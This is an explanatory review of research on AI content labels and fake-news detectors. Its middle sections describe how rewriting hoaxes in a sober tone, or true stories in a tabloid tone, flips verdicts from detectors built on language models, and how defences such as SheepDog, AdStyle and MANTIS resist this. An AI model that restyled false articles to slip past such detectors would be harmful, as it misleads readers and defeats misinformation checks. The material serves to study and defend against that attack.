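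Labels don't always affect what people believe. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Labelling a message as written by AI or by a human expert didn't change its effect, although most readers believed the label.

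The two results may differ because the tasks did. Readers can judge the reasons in an argument about student athletes without knowing who wrote it, but they can't tell from the headline "Council raises parking fees 2%" whether it is right, so the source matters more. If that explanation is correct, AI labels would do little against machine-written propaganda that argues for a view, and would make readers trust accurate machine-written headlines less.

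An AI label shows where a text came from, not whether it is accurate. An accurate headline written by a program may need a label and lose credibility as a result. A false headline written by an editor, such as "Council slashes parking fees", needs no label, and once readers are used to seeing labels on machine-written text, they might even trust it more because it has none.

Altay and Gilardi also tested labels that marked false headlines as false. According to *Readers Wary Of AI-Generated Headlines*, a summary of the study, these labels had a much stronger effect than the AI labels. But somebody has to check a headline before labelling it false, while a company can apply an AI label automatically.

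## What does restyling do to fake-news detectors?

Restyling a news article can reverse whether a fake-news detector classifies it as false, even when the article's claims stay the same. Many detectors use only the article's text, so they can't check its claims against the facts and have to rely partly on its style.

### Why detectors depend on style

Developers usually train a detector on articles that people have labelled true or false. The false articles in these collections are often more sensational than the true ones because they come from different kinds of outlet. The detector learns whatever separates the two groups, and it can learn differences in tone more easily than differences in accuracy.

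Suppose a collection has 100 false articles, 90 of them sensational, and 100 true ones, 90 of them sober. A program that classifies articles by tone alone gets 180 of the 200 right. If someone rewrites every article in the opposite tone, the same program gets only 20 right, far worse than guessing. The hoax about a 20% rise in parking fees sounds like fake news as "Drivers hammered by 20% parking shock" but not as "Council approves 20% increase in parking charges", although both versions are equally false.

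Style may indicate more about the outlet than about whether the story is true. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Potthast and colleagues in which stylistic features separated extremely partisan articles from mainstream ones with an F1 score of 0.78, but fake news from real news with a score of only 0.46.

### How much accuracy do detectors lose?

*Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2024) tested 13 detectors on restyled news. Ten were trained on labelled articles, and three were general language models prompted to classify articles as real or fake. The articles came from three collections: PolitiFact (450 articles about politics), GossipCop (7,916 about celebrities) and LUN (7,500, mostly about politics). A language model rewrote the true test articles in a tabloid style and the false ones in the style of mainstream news.

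The table gives F1 scores out of 100 before and after restyling. RoBERTa is a small language model that the researchers trained for the task, and SheepDog is their own detector.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
| Llama 2 | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |
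| SheepDog | 88.4 → 81.0 | 75.8 → 74.5 | 93.0 → 85.6 |

The fall of "up to 38%" that the paper reports is Llama 2's result on LUN. The drop is 38 percentage points, more than half of Llama 2's original score. RoBERTa also did worst on LUN, where the false articles are satire, hoaxes and propaganda. Wu and colleagues suggest that detectors trained on LUN rely more on style because each of these types has such a distinctive one.

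This test is probably harder on detectors than a real campaign would be, because a propagandist can make a hoax sound sober but can't make other newspapers rewrite their true stories in tabloid style. The F1 scores combine missed hoaxes with true stories flagged as fake, so they don't show how many more hoaxes the detectors missed.

Some of the rewrites may also have changed the claims. A check using GPT-3.5 on sober rewrites made to train SheepDog found that the original and the rewrite supported each other's central claim in 86% to 89% of comparisons. One published rewrite inserted "allegedly" into a claim about drug use, and an edit like that may justify a different verdict from the detector.

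### Training a detector to ignore style

SheepDog learns from each training article in three versions: the original, a sober rewrite and a sensational one. Its training minimizes the sum of three losses:

L = L_news + L_style + L_attr

- **L_news** is large when the detector misjudges the original article.
- **L_style** is large when its verdicts on the two rewrites differ from its verdict on the original. If it thinks the original is 90% likely to be false and the sober rewrite only 40%, it incurs a penalty.
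- **L_attr** is large when it fails to predict what is wrong with the content. The possible faults are a lack of credible sources, false or misleading information, bias, and conflict with reputable sources. GPT-3.5 chose the faults for each false article, and true articles have none.

Averaged across four sets of restyled articles, SheepDog beat the best of the other detectors by 2.6 points on PolitiFact, 2.8 on GossipCop and 15.7 on LUN. It also did at least as well as the other detectors on the original articles.

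Nearly all of the gain came from the rewrites. Without them, SheepDog's score on restyled LUN articles fell from 85.6 to 53.3, about the same as plain RoBERTa's. Removing only the list of faults lowered the score to 84.8, so the list did little for accuracy, though it may help a person understand a verdict.

A detector trained on a few fixed styles might memorize them. *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection* (Park, Han et al., 2025) addresses this with AdStyle, which changes the styles during training. In each round, a language model proposes new styles based on how much earlier ones confused the detector. AdStyle keeps a few that confuse the detector, differ from one another and preserve the articles' meaning, and the detector then trains on articles rewritten in those styles.

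On restyled PolitiFact articles, AdStyle had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for SheepDog and 0.85 for a detector with no special training. AdStyle's advantage over SheepDog was larger with only a tenth of the training articles (0.78 against 0.65) and negligible on GossipCop (0.872 against 0.867). The advantage also remained when a different company's model restyled the test articles, so AdStyle had learned more than the quirks of one model.

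*Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, 2026) extends the problem from tone to sentiment and presents a defence called AdSent. *MANTIS* (2026) adds another aspect of presentation, whether an article reads like public information or like an appeal for clicks and shares. Its detector trains on six rewrites of each article, focusing on whichever is currently hardest for it to classify. GPT-5 mini wrote the English rewrites. Two annotators checked 60 rewrites, half of them in Chinese, and found that 58 kept the factual claims.

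The table shows how often at least one of three rewrites overturned a verdict that had been correct.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 17.1% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no special training | 24.7% | 9.6% |
| SheepDog | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| AdSent | 8.6% | 12.9% |
| MANTIS | 7.5% | 5.1% |

SheepDog barely outperformed plain RoBERTa on PolitiFact, so a detector that resists one set of rewrites may not resist another. On that dataset, MANTIS led AdSent by about one article in a test set of only 90.

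Stable verdicts can also be wrong. DeepSeek changed few of its correct verdicts on GossipCop, but it had classified only 60% of the original articles correctly. MANTIS classified 79% of them correctly. After training on English articles, it was right about 61% of Chinese ones, where guessing would give 50%. Training can teach a detector to ignore tone, but the text of the parking hoax still doesn't show whether the council approved a rise of 2% or 20%.

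### Wrong but still confident

An editor could have a person check any article the detector is unsure about. This works only if the detector is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, tested this with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They used the same three collections and restyled test articles as Wu and colleagues, and did not train the models for the task.

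A model is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. To measure the calibration error, Singh and colleagues sorted the verdicts into ten groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of verdicts in the group) · |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model gives 60 verdicts with 90% confidence and 40 with 70%. If 54 of the 60 and 28 of the 40 are right, the calibration error is 0. If restyling reduces accuracy to 50% in both groups and confidence stays the same, the calibration error is 0.6 · 0.4 + 0.4 · 0.2 = 0.32.

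The real results were similar. In all nine combinations of model and collection, restyling cut accuracy to between 56% and 69% of its original value and raised the calibration error by 0.23 to 0.35. Llama's accuracy on LUN fell from 87% to about 49%, while its calibration error rose from 0.016 to 0.335. These figures imply that its average confidence on the restyled articles was at most 82%, a small drop that was not nearly enough to warn an editor. On the most damaging of the four restyled sets, every model did worse than guessing, with accuracy between 31% and 41%.

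In a separate test, Singh and colleagues compared sober rewrites with sensational or emotional ones. The sober rewrites changed the calibration error by −0.03 to +0.10, while the others raised it by 0.22 to 0.40. A likely reason is that sensational rewrites make even true articles sound like fake news.

The published figures don't establish that sober rewriting is harmless, because they combine true and false articles. A sober tone could help both hoaxes and true stories gain acceptance, and the two effects could cancel out. Singh and colleagues also caution that a single older model, GPT-3.5, wrote all the sober and sensational versions, and its sensational writing may be unusually uniform. They add that the rewrites may be unfamiliar text that would confuse the models on any task. Researchers could check for this by asking the models to identify the topics of the same rewritten articles.

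Larger models may depend less on tone. Lai rewrote true entertainment stories in the style of hard news, such as politics and crime reports, and tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The restyling had small, inconsistent effects. However, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 misclassified true entertainment stories as fake more often than true hard news, by 9 and 10 percentage points. In some of these errors, the models treated claims about private life as impossible to verify, so the misclassification seems to come partly from the subject. Lai did not test sensational rewrites or restyled false stories, so it is unclear whether the attacks that worked on smaller models would also work on these.

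### When machine writing counts as a sign of falsehood

A detector can also learn to treat machine writing as evidence of falsehood. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023), Su, Zhuo and colleagues trained detectors on true articles by people and false articles by people and ChatGPT. The larger version of RoBERTa correctly identified 99.9% of ChatGPT's false articles but only 78% of the human ones. When ChatGPT paraphrased true articles, the detector classified just 24% of them as true.

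All the machine-written text in the training data was false, so the detector wasn't trained to distinguish machine-written text from false text. After the researchers added paraphrased true articles, it correctly classified 91% of such articles as true. The share of human-written false articles it detected also rose, from 78% to 84%.

Detectors can also have the opposite bias and treat machine-written text as true. Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, trained a detector on true articles that were all machine-written and false articles that were all human-written. It caught only 4% of machine-written false articles, but 98% when a third of the false training articles were machine-written. A detector trained only on human-written articles, both true and false, did almost as well on machine text as on human text. The researchers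 recommend training on human-written articles when nobody knows how much of the news is machine-written.

Treating machine writing as a sign of fake news made some sense when few honest publishers used language models. It fails once newsrooms and propagandists use the same tools because, as Schuster and colleagues argued, a model's style is much the same whether its text is true or false. A detector with this bias could reject many of the 9% of American newspaper articles that Pangram labelled wholly or partly machine-written in 2025.

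Machine authorship may still be a reason to check an article more carefully. Russell and colleagues found that articles flagged as AI-generated were 8.2 times as likely to contain invented claims as those labelled as human-written. But if, for example, 1 in 200 articles labelled as human-written contained such a claim, only about 1 in 24 flagged articles would.

### Checking claims against evidence

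A detector can depend much less on style if it looks for evidence, just as software can compare a headline with its article. For the parking hoax, it would look for the council's minutes or a reliable report of the vote, neither of which changes when the hoax is rewritten in a sober tone.

However, finding and using evidence is hard. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested an open model with 9 billion parameters on 293 claims from three collections. One collection, AVeriTeC, has real-world claims and allows four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence. When the model searched only a small store of evidence selected by human annotators, it judged 65% of the AVeriTeC claims correctly. When it searched full collections of documents, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, depending on the collection.

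Some errors occurred after the program had found the right evidence. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The program retrieved a sentence that refuted the claim, and the model's written reasoning reached the correct conclusion, but the model entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no evidence supported this verdict, an automatic safeguard changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong. On AVeriTeC, such safeguards lowered accuracy by six points.

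A 2025 contest used a stricter measure, under which a correct verdict counted only if the program had also found good enough evidence (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025). *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) describes the winning system, which scored 0.33 on 1,000 new claims. The contest favoured efficient systems that others could reproduce, so larger models might do better.

These scores can't be compared directly with those of style-based detectors, which give one of two verdicts and are mostly tested on different texts. In practice, an evidence-based program can show its sources, so an editor can check the verdict, and it can report when it has found too little evidence. A style-based detector will give a verdict on the parking hoax even with no information about the council.

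Wording can still affect a program that uses evidence. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* measures how ordinary polishing of a claim, such as correcting its grammar, changes a model's estimate of whether the claim is supported. Some change may be justified, because polishing can alter the claim's meaning, for instance by turning "2%" into "roughly 2%".
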